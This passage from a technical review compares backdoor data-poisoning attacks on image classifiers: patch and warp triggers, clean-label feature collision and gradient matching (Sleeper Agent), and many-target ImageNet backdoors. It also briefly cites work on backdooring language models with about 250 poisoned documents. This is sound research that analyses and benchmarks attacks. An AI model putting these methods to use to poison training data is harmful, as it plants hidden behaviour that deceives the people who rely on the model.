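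$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \ \text{(frozen features)}, \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \ \text{(learned features)}.$$

An attacker with a hundredth as much poisoned data needs a trigger ten times as strong in the first case but only about three times as strong in the second.

For a patch of uniform contrast, doubling the width doubles the trigger strength $\alpha$, which grows with the square root of the number of changed pixels. In the frozen model, this has the same effect as quadrupling the amount of poisoned data, so size and rate should matter equally across the ranges that Abad and colleagues tested. In the model that learns features, it has the same effect as using sixteen times as much poisoned data. Their networks were only mostly frozen, so an advantage for size is plausible. The theory can't predict how large that advantage would be in such networks, because it assumes bell-shaped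 data and a model with a single learned feature.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* reports that ASR rises with the strength of the trigger used in training, peaks and then falls, both in its analysis and in experiments with ResNet-18. Abad and colleagues found no such peak, but their largest patch covers only 0.64% of the image, so their triggers may have been much too weak to reach it.

### Two subtler triggers

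Abad and colleagues also tested two attacks that slightly change the whole image, but only on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. WaNet warps the image smoothly. SSBA uses a neural network to hide a short text in the image, which produces a different faint pattern for every image.

SSBA and WaNet needed higher poisoning rates than patches did. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the highest ASR was 90% for SSBA and 59% for WaNet, compared with 99% for a patch. At 0.5%, SSBA reached at most 50%. WaNet reached at most 12%, which is barely above the ASR of a failed attack on CIFAR-10.

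These results may understate what the two attacks can do. WaNet normally poisons 10% of the images and randomly distorts another 20% without relabelling them, so that the network learns to respond only to the trigger's distortion. Mostly frozen networks are also a hard test for WaNet. Training on ImageNet teaches a network to recognise a dog in many poses and from many angles, so its features may change little when a picture is slightly bent.

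### Clean accuracy

Poisoning hardly affected the networks' clean accuracy. The table gives the change in percentage points between unpoisoned models and those trained at a poisoning rate of 2%.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | −0.19 | −0.77 | −0.84 |
| GoogLeNet | −0.17 | −0.36 | −0.28 |
| ResNet-152 | −0.64 | −0.32 | −2.06 |
| VGG-19 | +0.21 | −0.25 | −0.33 |

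Abad and colleagues conjectured that the loss of accuracy is greater for large datasets and strong models. Only the ResNet-152 result on Tiny ImageNet clearly supports this. GoogLeNet lost slightly less accuracy on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and AlexNet and VGG each lost nearly the same amount on both datasets.

### VGG's weakness and AlexNet's resistance

VGG-19 usually had the highest ASR, especially on CIFAR-10 and at the lowest poisoning rate. ResNet and GoogLeNet caught up as the poisoning rate increased. AlexNet usually had the lowest ASR on all three datasets.

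There was an exception on CIFAR-10, where small black or white patches in the middle of the image worked on AlexNet but failed on the other three networks. AlexNet's resistance was therefore mostly to small patches away from the centre.

Abad and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influence a prediction, to see how the networks responded to a black patch in the top left corner. In the backdoored GoogLeNet, ResNet and VGG, the highlighted area moved to the patch when it was present, but in AlexNet the highlighting stayed spread across the whole image. This is consistent with AlexNet having barely learned the backdoor, but it doesn't explain why.

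AlexNet was even more resistant at first, with an ASR of nearly 0% when Abad and colleagues froze its layers as they had for the other networks. They then unfroze the layers one at a time, starting from the output, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. ASR rose sharply at about the point where, by their account, all three fully connected layers became trainable. They used this set-up for the main experiments.

But their descriptions of it conflict. In one place they write that they retrained the fully connected layers and froze the convolutional ones, and in another that they also unfroze some convolutional layers. They place the jump in ASR at the "7th parameter". In PyTorch's AlexNet, the first ten sets of parameters belong to convolutional layers, so if they used this numbering, ASR jumped only after some convolutional layers were trainable.

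Abad and colleagues concluded from these results that backdoors are easier to plant when a network trains from scratch. The evidence is indirect because they don't report training the other three networks from scratch. Seddik and Seddik support the general idea with a test on artificial data that matched the averages and spread of MNIST's 3s and 8s. They poisoned 1% of one class, and the same trigger had an ASR of 97% with a learned feature and 15% without one.

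### Does capacity explain the ranking?

Abad and colleagues thought that higher-capacity networks are more vulnerable because they can memorise more patterns, even from a few images. VGG has the most neurons of the four. But the ranking does not closely follow the number of parameters, counted here for the standard PyTorch versions with ten output classes.

| Network | All parameters | Parameters trained | Vulnerability to patches |
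|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 140 million | about 52,000 | usually highest |
| ResNet-152 | 58 million | about 172,000 | intermediate |
| GoogLeNet | 5.6 million | about 25,000 | intermediate |
| AlexNet | 57 million | at least 54.6 million | usually lowest |

GoogLeNet has a tenth as many parameters as AlexNet but was easier to backdoor. AlexNet and ResNet-152 are almost the same size. Capacity looks like an even worse explanation for how easy a network is to backdoor if only the trained parameters count, since those have to store the backdoor. AlexNet had about a thousand times as many trained parameters as VGG.

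Poor accuracy also does not fully explain why small patches failed on AlexNet, because they failed even on MNIST, where it was nearly as accurate as the other networks. Its Tiny ImageNet results are of little use for understanding backdoors in working classifiers, because its clean accuracy there was only about 22%.

Abad and colleagues also suggested that the placement of dropout matters. In AlexNet, dropout switches off half of the last convolutional layer's outputs at each training step. If only one of these outputs responds to the trigger, dropout hides the trigger half the time, and the network trains on what is effectively an ordinary image with the wrong label. If five outputs respond, all of them are off only about 3% of the time. This might explain why AlexNet needed larger patches. But VGG learned the backdoor easily, even though it also has dropout directly before its final layer,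 which was the only layer Abad and colleagues trained apart from the batch-normalisation layers. Retraining AlexNet without dropout would be a simple test, but they did not report one.

Two other differences could matter at least as much. The first is batch normalisation. Abad and colleagues left these layers trainable in VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet, so training could strengthen or weaken signals throughout those networks, including any response to the patch. AlexNet has no such layers, so freezing everything except its last layer left it much more thoroughly frozen than the others.

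AlexNet also samples images more coarsely. Its first filters are 11 pixels wide and move four pixels at a time. Those in ResNet and GoogLeNet are seven pixels wide and move two at a time, and VGG's are three pixels wide and move one at a time. This order matches the ranking in vulnerability. The smallest patch on an enlarged MNIST image is only about three pixels wide, so AlexNet's filters could easily blur it into the background. Coarse sampling can't be the full explanation, though, because small patches in the middle of CIFAR-10 images did work on AlexNet.

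Results from other set-ups suggest that the ranking of these architectures depends on the set-up. Jin and colleagues backdoored AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with an ASR above 90%, although they poisoned at least 10% of the data. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, VGG was harder to backdoor than ResNet on CIFAR-10, the reverse of what Abad and colleagues found.

### ResNet-50 and NASNet on flowers and CIFAR-10

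In an earlier study, *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared three networks on the small images of CIFAR-10 and on 4,242 photographs of five kinds of flower, at 224×224 pixels. The networks were ResNet-50, NASNet (designed by an automated search) and NASNet-Mobile (a smaller version of NASNet). They started from versions trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on the poisoned data.

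They replaced 10% of the target class with triggered images from other classes, which is about 1% of CIFAR-10 and 1.7% to 2.5% of the flower images, depending on the target class. The triggers were a black square in a fixed place, the same square in random places, a faint pattern of vertical waves, and a "low-variance" pattern built from the directions in which the training images differ least. The table gives the average ASR over all target classes.

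| Trigger | Dataset | ResNet-50 | NASNet | NASNet-Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, fixed place | Flowers | 75% | 65% | 33% |
| Square, fixed place | CIFAR-10 | 74% | 74% | 67% |
| Square, random place | Flowers | 64% | 58% | 15% |
| Square, random place | CIFAR-10 | 61% | 53% | 43% |
| Waves | Flowers | 24% | 18% | 14% |
| Waves | CIFAR-10 | 90% | 63% | 79% |
| Low-variance pattern | Flowers | 26% | 6% | 12% |
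| Low-variance pattern | CIFAR-10 | 55% | 6% | 16% |

The effect of the dataset depended on both the trigger and the network. For ResNet-50, the fixed square worked equally well on both datasets, but the waves were far more effective on CIFAR-10. For NASNet-Mobile, even the fixed square was twice as effective on CIFAR-10.

The success of the fixed square on flowers also shows that an off-centre patch can work on photographs of 224×224 pixels. It was 22 pixels wide and 22 pixels from the top and left edges, so it covered about 1% of the image, somewhat more than the largest patch in the 2023 experiments, and moderate cropping would not have removed it. The flower task also has only five classes, compared with 200 in Tiny ImageNet, so several differences could explain why corner patches failed there. (A square this size, this far from the edges, doesn't fit in a 32×32 image, so Truong and colleagues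 presumably enlarged the CIFAR-10 images first.)

The low-variance pattern was the weakest trigger in five of the six combinations of network and dataset. However, Truong and colleagues made it half transparent to keep it from being too obvious, while the squares were solid. Because of this difference, the result may not contradict the theory that low-variance directions are the most effective.

ResNet-50 had the highest ASR in every row, tying with NASNet in one. It was also the least accurate of the three networks on clean CIFAR-10 images, at 69% to 74%, compared with 92% to 93% for NASNet. A relatively poor classifier can therefore still be easy to backdoor, which is another reason to doubt that low accuracy alone protected AlexNet.

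NASNet and NASNet-Mobile share a basic design, so comparing them tests the effect of capacity better than comparing AlexNet and VGG. For the two squares, the larger network had a higher ASR on both datasets, but for the waves and the low-variance pattern, the smaller one did in three of four cases. The effect of size appears to depend on the trigger.

Some of these gaps may be noise, since each average comes from one run per target class. When Truong and colleagues repeated the fixed-square attack on ResNet-50 with the flowers dataset, using ten runs per class, the average ASR was 82% instead of 75%. In the same experiment, adding a penalty that changes how the classes cluster in the network's latent features cut the ASR to 51%. This one training change lowered the ASR by 31 points, compared with the 42-point gap between ResNet-50 and NASNet-Mobile.

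The number of classes the poisoned images came from also mattered. With the same number of poisoned images, the wave trigger on CIFAR-10 had an ASR of 97% on ResNet-50 when the images came from all the other classes, but 58% when they came from one. The same change lowered the ASR from 73% to 27% on NASNet and from 85% to 40% on NASNet-Mobile. Many early MNIST experiments used a single source class, which is another difference from later work.

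Truong and colleagues then fine-tuned the backdoored networks on a smaller set of clean images. ASR for the fixed square fell to 9% or less in every case except NASNet on flowers, where it was still 18%.

### Newer evidence on network size

*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) formalises the idea that spare capacity makes backdoors possible. It defines the "memorization capacity" of a family of classifiers as, roughly, how many irrelevant sets of images it can memorise on top of the correct answers. No backdoor attack of the kind it considers can succeed if this capacity is zero, and an attacker can plant $k$ different triggers at once if it is at least $k$. This result shows that a backdoored classifier exists, but not how easily training will produce one or whether doubling the capacity would raise ASR. Any network used for photographs probably has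 enough spare capacity for one patch.

Limiting a model's complexity can still help defend against backdoors. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) identified settings in which simpler models were accurate on clean images and the trigger had little effect. The range of these settings was narrower when the attacker poisoned more training images or used a larger, more visible trigger.

More recent experiments that change only the size of an image classifier have given conflicting results. In *IU* (2026), a many-target attack had a higher ASR on ResNet-50 than on ResNet-18 under the same settings. ResNet-50 was also more accurate on clean images, so generally better features could explain the gap. Capacity may also matter more for a many-target backdoor than for a single patch, because the network has to store many triggers or responses.

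*How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested smaller networks. In knowledge distillation, a "student" network learns to copy the outputs of a "teacher", here a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Narrowing the student's last block cut the network from 11.17 million parameters to 3.01 million. ASR remained high even for the smallest version, so capacity did not limit the backdoor over this range.

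*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attack that was less effective on a larger network. It plants the backdoor when a trained network is compressed by rounding its weights, choosing which to round up and which to round down, so it needs no poisoned training images. On CIFAR-10, its ASR fell from 87.77% on ResNet-18 to 70.76% on ResNet-34. The paper attributes the drop to ResNet's residual structure. But changing a larger share of the weights strengthened the attack again, so the deeper network may have needed more changes to carry the signal to its output.

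Abad and colleagues (2025) tested newer architectures, including a vision transformer, but only one size of each, so their results can't separate the effect of size from that of design either.

There is more evidence on model size for language models, and it is also mixed. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025) compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more quickly. In a joint experiment, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The smallest of these models has about ten times as many parameters as ResNet-152, and all of them were poisoned with text rather than image patches.

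## Poisoned images that keep their correct labels

In their 2023 experiments, Abad and colleagues relabelled every image they poisoned, so someone looking through the training set could have found a picture of a frog with a coloured square on it, labelled as a truck. Clean-label attacks leave the labels correct, and some also keep the trigger out of the training images. These attacks are usually much less effective, though how much less depends on how the victim trains the network.

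### Why correct labels weaken a trigger

In the single-layer digit classifier, training changes the weight from the bright corner pixel to the target class "1" in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives to "1". Once the model has learned to recognise digits, $p$ might be 0.02 for a 7 labelled "1" and 0.98 for a genuine 1 with the same bright pixel. The weight then grows in proportion to 0.98 for the 7 and 0.02 for the 1. The correctly labelled image strengthens the trigger only 1/49 as much, because the model can already classify it from the shape of the digit.

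If this is right, clean-label attacks should work better on images that are hard to classify. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this by selecting hard images of the target class to poison. They counted an image as hard if its latent features, in a network pretrained on other data, were far from those of its nearest neighbours in the class. They used the Narcissus trigger, whose pattern is optimised, and the SIG trigger, which lays faint stripes over the image.

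| Attack | Easy images | Random images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus on CIFAR-10 | 13.1% | 56.2% | 89.7% |
| Narcissus on Tiny ImageNet | 1.9% | 90.4% | 95.8% |
| SIG on Tiny ImageNet | 2.9% | 13.8% | 38.5% |

The CIFAR-10 attack poisoned only 25 images, so the choice of images can matter a great deal when there are few of them.

An older attack, the clean-label backdoor (CLBD), adds faint noise to images so that a trained model tends to misclassify them, then pastes a patch on top.

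### Feature collision

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, hid the trigger as well. Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify slot machines with a patch as terriers. The attacker takes a photograph of a terrier, $t$, and a photograph of a slot machine with the patch, $\tilde{s}$, and looks for an image $z$ that solves

$$\min_z \lVert f(z) - f(\tilde{s}) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z - t \rVert_\infty < \epsilon,$$

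where $f$ gives the latent features at an inner layer. The constraint keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ brightness levels of the terrier photograph, usually 16 out of 255. The result still looks like a terrier and has the label "terrier", but its latent features resemble those of the slot machine with the patch.

If the victim retrains only the last layer, that layer receives almost the same features and label as it would from a mislabelled slot machine, so the correct label should no longer be a disadvantage. With 100 poisoned images, this hidden-trigger attack (HTBD) had an ASR of 56%, only slightly below the 58% for BadNets, which puts visible patches on mislabelled images.

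For those results, Saha and colleagues took an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet and retrained its last layer to separate two ImageNet classes. They report accuracy on triggered images. With only two classes, every error on those images is a success for the attacker, so the ASR is 100% minus that accuracy.

| Dataset | Poisoned images added | Clean images in the target class | Trigger's share of the image | ASR |
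|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 100 | 800 | 1.8% | 56% |
| ImageNet | 400 | 800 | 1.8% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 800 | 7.2% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 800 | 1,500 | 6.25% | 82% |

In the paper's main results, the attack succeeded more often on CIFAR-10 (82%) than on ImageNet (56%). But the CIFAR-10 attack used more poison and a relatively larger trigger, always in the same corner, while the ImageNet trigger appeared in random places. When poisoned images made up about a third of the target class on both datasets, the gap shrank to three percentage points. The attack also worked between similar classes, with an ASR of 58% for pairs of dog breeds.

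The number of classes mattered more. With 400 poisoned images and one source class, the ASR was 69% in a classifier with 20 ImageNet classes but 36% in one with all 1,000. With 1,000 poisoned images, the larger classifier's ASR rose to 63%. In the 20-class classifier, the ASR fell to 31% when the trigger had to work on images from every other class, because a few hundred poisoned images cannot match such varied features.

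HTBD also depends on the victim keeping the features that the attacker used. When Saha and colleagues matched features at the last convolutional layer, the ASR was 50% if the victim retrained only the final layer and 35% if the victim retrained all three fully connected layers.

### Gradient matching

A network trained from scratch has no fixed features to imitate. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, therefore matched gradients, the directions in which training moves the network's weights. Let $g_a$ be the gradient that would teach the network to assign triggered images of the source class to the target class. Let $g_p$ be the average gradient from the poisoned images with their correct labels. The attack makes small changes to the poisoned images that minimise

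$$1 - \frac{g_p \cdot g_a}{\lVert g_p \rVert\,\lVert g_a \rVert}.$$

This is zero when the two gradients point the same way. Ordinary training on the poisoned images then moves the weights as if the network were learning the backdoor, although those images don't contain the trigger.

The attacker can't see the victim's network, so Souri and colleagues calculated the gradients on a substitute. They retrained the substitute on the poisoned data several times while crafting the poisons, and chose to poison the target-class images that had the largest gradients, which tend to be the ones the model classifies worst. Retraining the substitute and selecting images this way raised the ASR from 34% to 85% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

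They also compared Sleeper Agent with HTBD and CLBD on networks trained from scratch. The table includes MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network designed for phones. In every row, the attacker poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images, or 1% of the data, changing them by up to 16 brightness levels.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper Agent, main experiment | 85.3% | 72.9% | 75.2% |
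| Sleeper Agent, comparison experiment | 78.8% | 76.0% | 86.6% |
| HTBD, comparison experiment | 3.5% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| CLBD, comparison experiment | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.7% |

ResNet-18 was the most vulnerable to Sleeper Agent in one experiment and VGG11 in the other. These results do not establish a ranking of the three architectures, because the ASR depends heavily on which pair of classes the attacker chooses and standard errors in the main experiment were 5 to 6 points.

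Knowing the architecture made a clearer difference to the attacker. Poisoned images made with a single ResNet-18 had an ASR of only 29% on MobileNetV2 and 32% on VGG11. Making them with several networks of other architectures raised these rates to 42% and 55%.

Souri and colleagues then attacked ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

| Poisoned images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.7% | not tested |
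| 250 | 72.5% | 27.3% |
| 500 | 85.3% | 44.0% |

With the same number of poisoned images, the attack was at most about half as effective on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. But at a similar poisoning rate, ImageNet looks more vulnerable, because 500 images are only about 0.04% of its training set, while 50 images are 0.1% of CIFAR-10's.

The set-ups also differed in ways that favoured the attack on CIFAR-10. The trigger covered 6.25% of the image on CIFAR-10 but 1.8% on ImageNet, and Souri and colleagues retrained the substitute four times for CIFAR-10 but twice for ImageNet. The ASR on CIFAR-10 was 71% with two rounds of retraining, and the ASR on ImageNet was 50.5% with a trigger covering 4% of the image. Together, these changes halve the original gap of 41 points.

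### One benchmark for six attacks

HTBD's collapse on networks trained from scratch was unsurprising, because *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) had already shown how much clean-label results depend on the experimental set-up. The researchers approximately reproduced the original experiments on CIFAR-10, then changed one part of each set-up at a time.

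| Set-up | CLBD | HTBD |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 86% | 69% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 80% | 18% |
| Standard image normalisation, flips and crops | 1% | 11% |
| Features pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 2% | 25% |

HTBD was originally used against a variant of AlexNet, so AlexNet was much easier to backdoor here than ResNet-18. Abad and colleagues found the opposite with visible patches and relabelled images. Random flips and crops, which are routine in training, nearly eliminated CLBD's effect and weakened HTBD more than switching from AlexNet to ResNet-18 did.

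For their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues limited every attack to changes of 8 brightness levels and every backdoor trigger to a 5×5 patch. They ran 100 trials for most tests, choosing the classes and images at random. The success rate is the share of trials in which the network gives a chosen test image the attacker's label.

The CIFAR-10 transfer-learning test uses a network pretrained on CIFAR-100. The victim trains only the last layer, using 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. The victim's network is the attacker's own ResNet-18 in the "known network" test and VGG11 or MobileNetV2 in the "other networks" test. A separate test trains all three architectures from scratch on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, with 500 poisoned images.

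On Tiny ImageNet, the networks are pretrained on half of the 200 classes and retrained on the other half, with 250 poisoned images. The attacker knows one of the networks, VGG16. The others are ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2. Only VGG16 is also trained from scratch, in 25 trials with 250 poisoned images among the 100,000 training images.

Only CLBD and HTBD are backdoor attacks. The other four attacks use no trigger and aim to make the network misclassify one particular test image. Their success on that image is no evidence that they could plant a trigger that works on new images.

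| Attack | CIFAR-10, known network | CIFAR-10, other networks | CIFAR-10, from scratch | Tiny ImageNet, known network | Tiny ImageNet, other networks | Tiny ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLBD (backdoor) | 5.0% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| HTBD (backdoor) | 10.0% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Feature Collision (one image) | 22.0% | 7.0% | 1.3% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
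| Convex Polytope (one image) | 33.0% | 7.0% | 0.7% | 14.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope (one image) | 85.0% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44.0% |
| Witches' Brew (one image) | not tested | not tested | 26.0% | not tested | not tested | 32.0% |

Even the 5% and 10% success rates of the two backdoors on CIFAR-10 may overstate their effect. The retrained ResNet-18 was about 80% accurate, so it would choose the attacker's class about 2% of the time without a backdoor if its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. The paper's appendix also reports lower rates for the same two tests, 3% for CLBD and 2% for HTBD.

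The differences between architectures were just as small for backdoors. After training from scratch, CLBD succeeded in 0%, 1% and 2% of trials on ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG11, and HTBD in 0%, 4% and 1%. (HTBD's published average of 2.7% doesn't match these three figures, which average 1.7%.) Witches' Brew, which uses gradient matching to target a single image, succeeded in 45%, 25% and 8%. ResNet-18 may be easier to poison, or the attack may have worked better on it because the attacker also used a ResNet-18 to make the poisoned images.

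The larger dataset was sometimes easier to attack. When models were trained from scratch, Bullseye Polytope's success rate was 2.3% on CIFAR-10 and 44% on Tiny ImageNet, even though Tiny ImageNet had twice as much data and half as many poisoned images (250 instead of 500). However, those 250 images were half of a Tiny ImageNet class, while the 500 were only a tenth of a CIFAR-10 class.

This benchmark did not include Sleeper Agent. When Souri and colleagues limited the attack to changes of 8 brightness levels, its ASR on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 was still 37%, but its 8×8 trigger was larger than the benchmark allows.

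### Poisoning rate or poison count?

Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested whether the poisoning rate is a fair measure of an attacker's budget. They kept the rate at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which raised the number of poisoned images from 5 to 500. In set-ups close to the originals, CLBD's success rate was 4% with 200 poisoned images out of 20,000 and 92% with 500 out of 50,000. HTBD's rose from 26% with 5 poisoned images to 50% with 50, then stayed between 50% and 62%. Convex Polytope's fell from 100% to 26%.

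They concluded that a fixed percentage does not allow a fair comparison between datasets of different sizes. The CLBD result is strong evidence of this, but a larger training set also produces a better classifier, which could itself change how easily the attack succeeds.

A fixed poison count is not a fair budget either. In a separate test, Schwarzschild and colleagues varied the poison count but kept the training set at 2,500 images. These results can be compared at the same poison count with those from larger training sets, since all come from the transfer-learning benchmark.

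| Attack | 25 poisoned of 2,500 | 250 poisoned of 25,000 | 250 poisoned of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision (one image) | 22% | 14% | 93% |
| Convex Polytope (one image) | 33% | 2% | 49% |
| HTBD (backdoor) | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| CLBD (backdoor) | 5% | 1% | 1% |

With 250 poisoned images, Feature Collision nearly always succeeded on the small training set but seldom on the large one. Its success rate was more stable when the poisoning rate stayed at 1%, but Convex Polytope's was not. The two backdoor attacks were too weak in this setting to show a pattern.

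In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and its partners, the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model stayed nearly constant at about 250, even though the larger models trained on far more text. The clean-label tests on image classifiers that allow a comparison have not shown the same pattern. With the number of poisoned images fixed, Sleeper Agent's ASR was much lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and HTBD's ASR roughly halved when the number of classes rose from 20 to 1,000. In both cases, though, the number of classes changed along with the amount of data.

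### The limit set by the size of a class

A clean-label attack that poisons only the target class can poison at most 10% of CIFAR-10, 1% of CIFAR-100 and about 0.1% of ImageNet-1K. Few attackers could control a whole class. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class, the most common source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. An attacker who controlled a tenth of one ImageNet class would have at most 130 images, or 0.01% of the dataset.

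By this standard, the ImageNet attacks assume a powerful attacker. Sleeper Agent's 500 poisoned images are at least 38% of an ImageNet class. HTBD adds its poisoned images to the class instead of altering existing ones, but 1,000 additions would nearly double even the largest class.

An attacker can avoid the limit by poisoning images from other classes without relabelling them. Gradient matching allows this because it requires only the right gradient, not a particular label. When Souri and colleagues chose images from all CIFAR-10 classes, Sleeper Agent had an ASR of 42% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 67% at 3%. It reached 85% at 1% when all the poisoned images came from the target class.

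### Attackers who have only the target class

Sleeper Agent requires data from the other classes to train its substitute network. Nguyen and colleagues considered an attacker who supplies one class and knows nothing about the rest of the dataset or the victim's network. This attacker can still find hard images with a public pretrained network, as in the Narcissus and SIG experiments. The attacker can also train a substitute to tell the target class from unrelated pictures, then poison the images on which the substitute does worst.

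The table shows how selection with a network pretrained on labelled ImageNet images changed the ASR on CIFAR-10. The attacker poisoned 10% of the airplane class, or 1% of the dataset, and the victim trained from scratch.

| Trigger | ResNet-18, random images | ResNet-18, hard images | VGG-19, random images | VGG-19, hard images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | 45.0% | 92.1% | 78.4% | 89.6% |
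| Faint picture over the whole image | 37.6% | 60.9% | 23.8% | 38.8% |
| Faint stripes (SIG) | 60.5% | 85.4% | 45.5% | 74.4% |

When the poisoned images were chosen at random, VGG-19 was much more vulnerable than ResNet-18 to the patch but less vulnerable to the other two triggers. Choosing hard images almost eliminated the difference for the patch. An experiment with only one trigger and one way of choosing images could therefore have shown either network to be more vulnerable.

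The patch barely worked on German traffic signs, even though those images were also 32×32 pixels. Poisoning 300 random images of one sign gave an ASR of 6% on ResNet-18, whereas poisoning 250 on CIFAR-10 gave 31%, so the number of poisoned images does not explain the low ASR. Choosing hard images with the same pretrained network raised the ASR on signs to only 21%. The patch may have worked poorly because signs of the same type look so alike that the network can classify nearly all of them without it. The stripes worked much better, with an ASR of 49% when the poisoned images were chosen at random.

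## Backdoors that reach every ImageNet class

An attacker who plants a backdoor with one target class has to choose that class before the victim trains the network. With a many-target backdoor, the attacker can choose the target later, potentially from all 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K. The simplest way to build such a backdoor is to run 1,000 attacks at once, with a separate trigger for each class.

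If an attacker divides $m$ poisoned images equally among $K$ classes, each trigger appears on only $m/K$ images. The table gives this number for 12,000 poisoned images on ImageNet-1K and on three larger datasets built from the biggest classes of the full ImageNet.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Poisoning rate | Poisoned images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 0.94% | 12 |
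| ImageNet-2K | 2,000 | 3,024,392 | 0.40% | 6 |
| ImageNet-4K | 4,000 | 5,513,146 | 0.22% | 3 |
| ImageNet-6K | 6,000 | 7,804,447 | 0.15% | 2 |

Dirty-label attacks with one target class often use hundreds of poisoned images. Using just 130 per class to target all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes would poison about 10% of the dataset.

Triggers for different classes can also become hard to tell apart. The older One-to-N attack uses the same patch for every target class and changes only its brightness. *FFCBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested it on pretrained networks with 20% of the training images poisoned, so poisoned examples were plentiful. On ResNet-18, its ASR was 42% with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, 6% with 90 classes of animals and 12% with 100 ImageNet classes. If the targets are spread evenly over the 256 brightness levels, the gap between them shrinks from about 25 levels with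 ten targets to two or three with a hundred.

### Related triggers for related classes

Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, needed far fewer poisoned images because they gave similar classes similar triggers. Each trigger is a pattern of 30 cells in two colours. Each cell represents a direction in a pretrained classifier's latent features along which the classes differ strongly, and its colour shows whether the trigger's class is above or below average in that direction. Two breeds of terrier should therefore have nearly the same pattern, while a terrier and a teapot should differ in many cells.

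Every poisoned image contains all 30 cells, so an image for one class also helps the network learn the triggers for other classes, which would not happen if the triggers were unrelated. If each cell has each colour for about half the classes, then 2,000 poisoned images show each colour of each cell about 1,000 times, even though any complete pattern may appear only twice.

A simplified model shows how the network could combine the cells. Write the two colours as $+1$ and $-1$, and let $b_{k,i}$ be the colour of cell $i$ in the pattern for class $k$. Suppose the network learns that a cell adds $a$ to the score of every class with the same colour in that position and subtracts $a$ from the others. The trigger for target class $t$ then changes the score of class $k$ by

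$$\Delta s_k = a\sum_{i=1}^{30} b_{t,i}\,b_{k,i} = a\,(30 - 2d_{tk}),$$

where $d_{tk}$ is the number of cells in which the two patterns differ. The target gains $30a$, and a class that differs from it in ten cells gains only $10a$. The network has only 30 associations to learn, however many classes there are. The weakness of the scheme is that classes with identical patterns gain equally.

Schneider and colleagues assumed an attacker who can alter and relabel training images but can't see the victim's network. They trained ResNet-18 from scratch on ImageNet-1K with two forms of the trigger. One was a black-and-white patch covering 3.8% of the image in the top left corner, and the other was a pattern of coloured blocks blended into the whole image at 20% strength. As a baseline, they gave each class a random pattern of the same size in the same place.

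| Poisoned images | Per class | Related patches | Random patches | Related blends | Random blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (0.16%) | 2 | 80.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 (0.39%) | 5 | 95.5% | 2.1% | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| 8,000 (0.62%) | 8 | 95.7% | 100% | 92.9% | 0.1% |

These figures are averages over all thousand target classes. A network unaffected by the triggers assigns each test image to exactly one class, so its average ASR over $K$ targets is $1/K$, or 0.1% here. The random blends never exceeded this. Clean accuracy was 68.5% without poison and between 68.5% and 69.8% with it.

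ASR varied widely between classes, which the average doesn't show. With 2,000 poisoned images, the median class had an ASR of 98%, while at least one class had an ASR of zero.

With 8,000 poisoned images, random patches did better than related ones. Schneider and colleagues explain that 30 cells are too few to give every class its own pattern. When two classes share a pattern, the same trigger can't lead to both, so their average ASR is at most 50%. If this accounts for the whole shortfall of 4.3 points, about 86 of the thousand classes share a pattern with one other class. More cells would separate them, but the researchers expect the network to need more poisoned images in that case.

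They also tested directly whether poisoning for one class helps attacks on other classes. They poisoned a single image for each of 100 classes and varied the number of poisoned images for the remaining 900. As that number grew, ASR on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to over 70%. There was no such effect with random patches.

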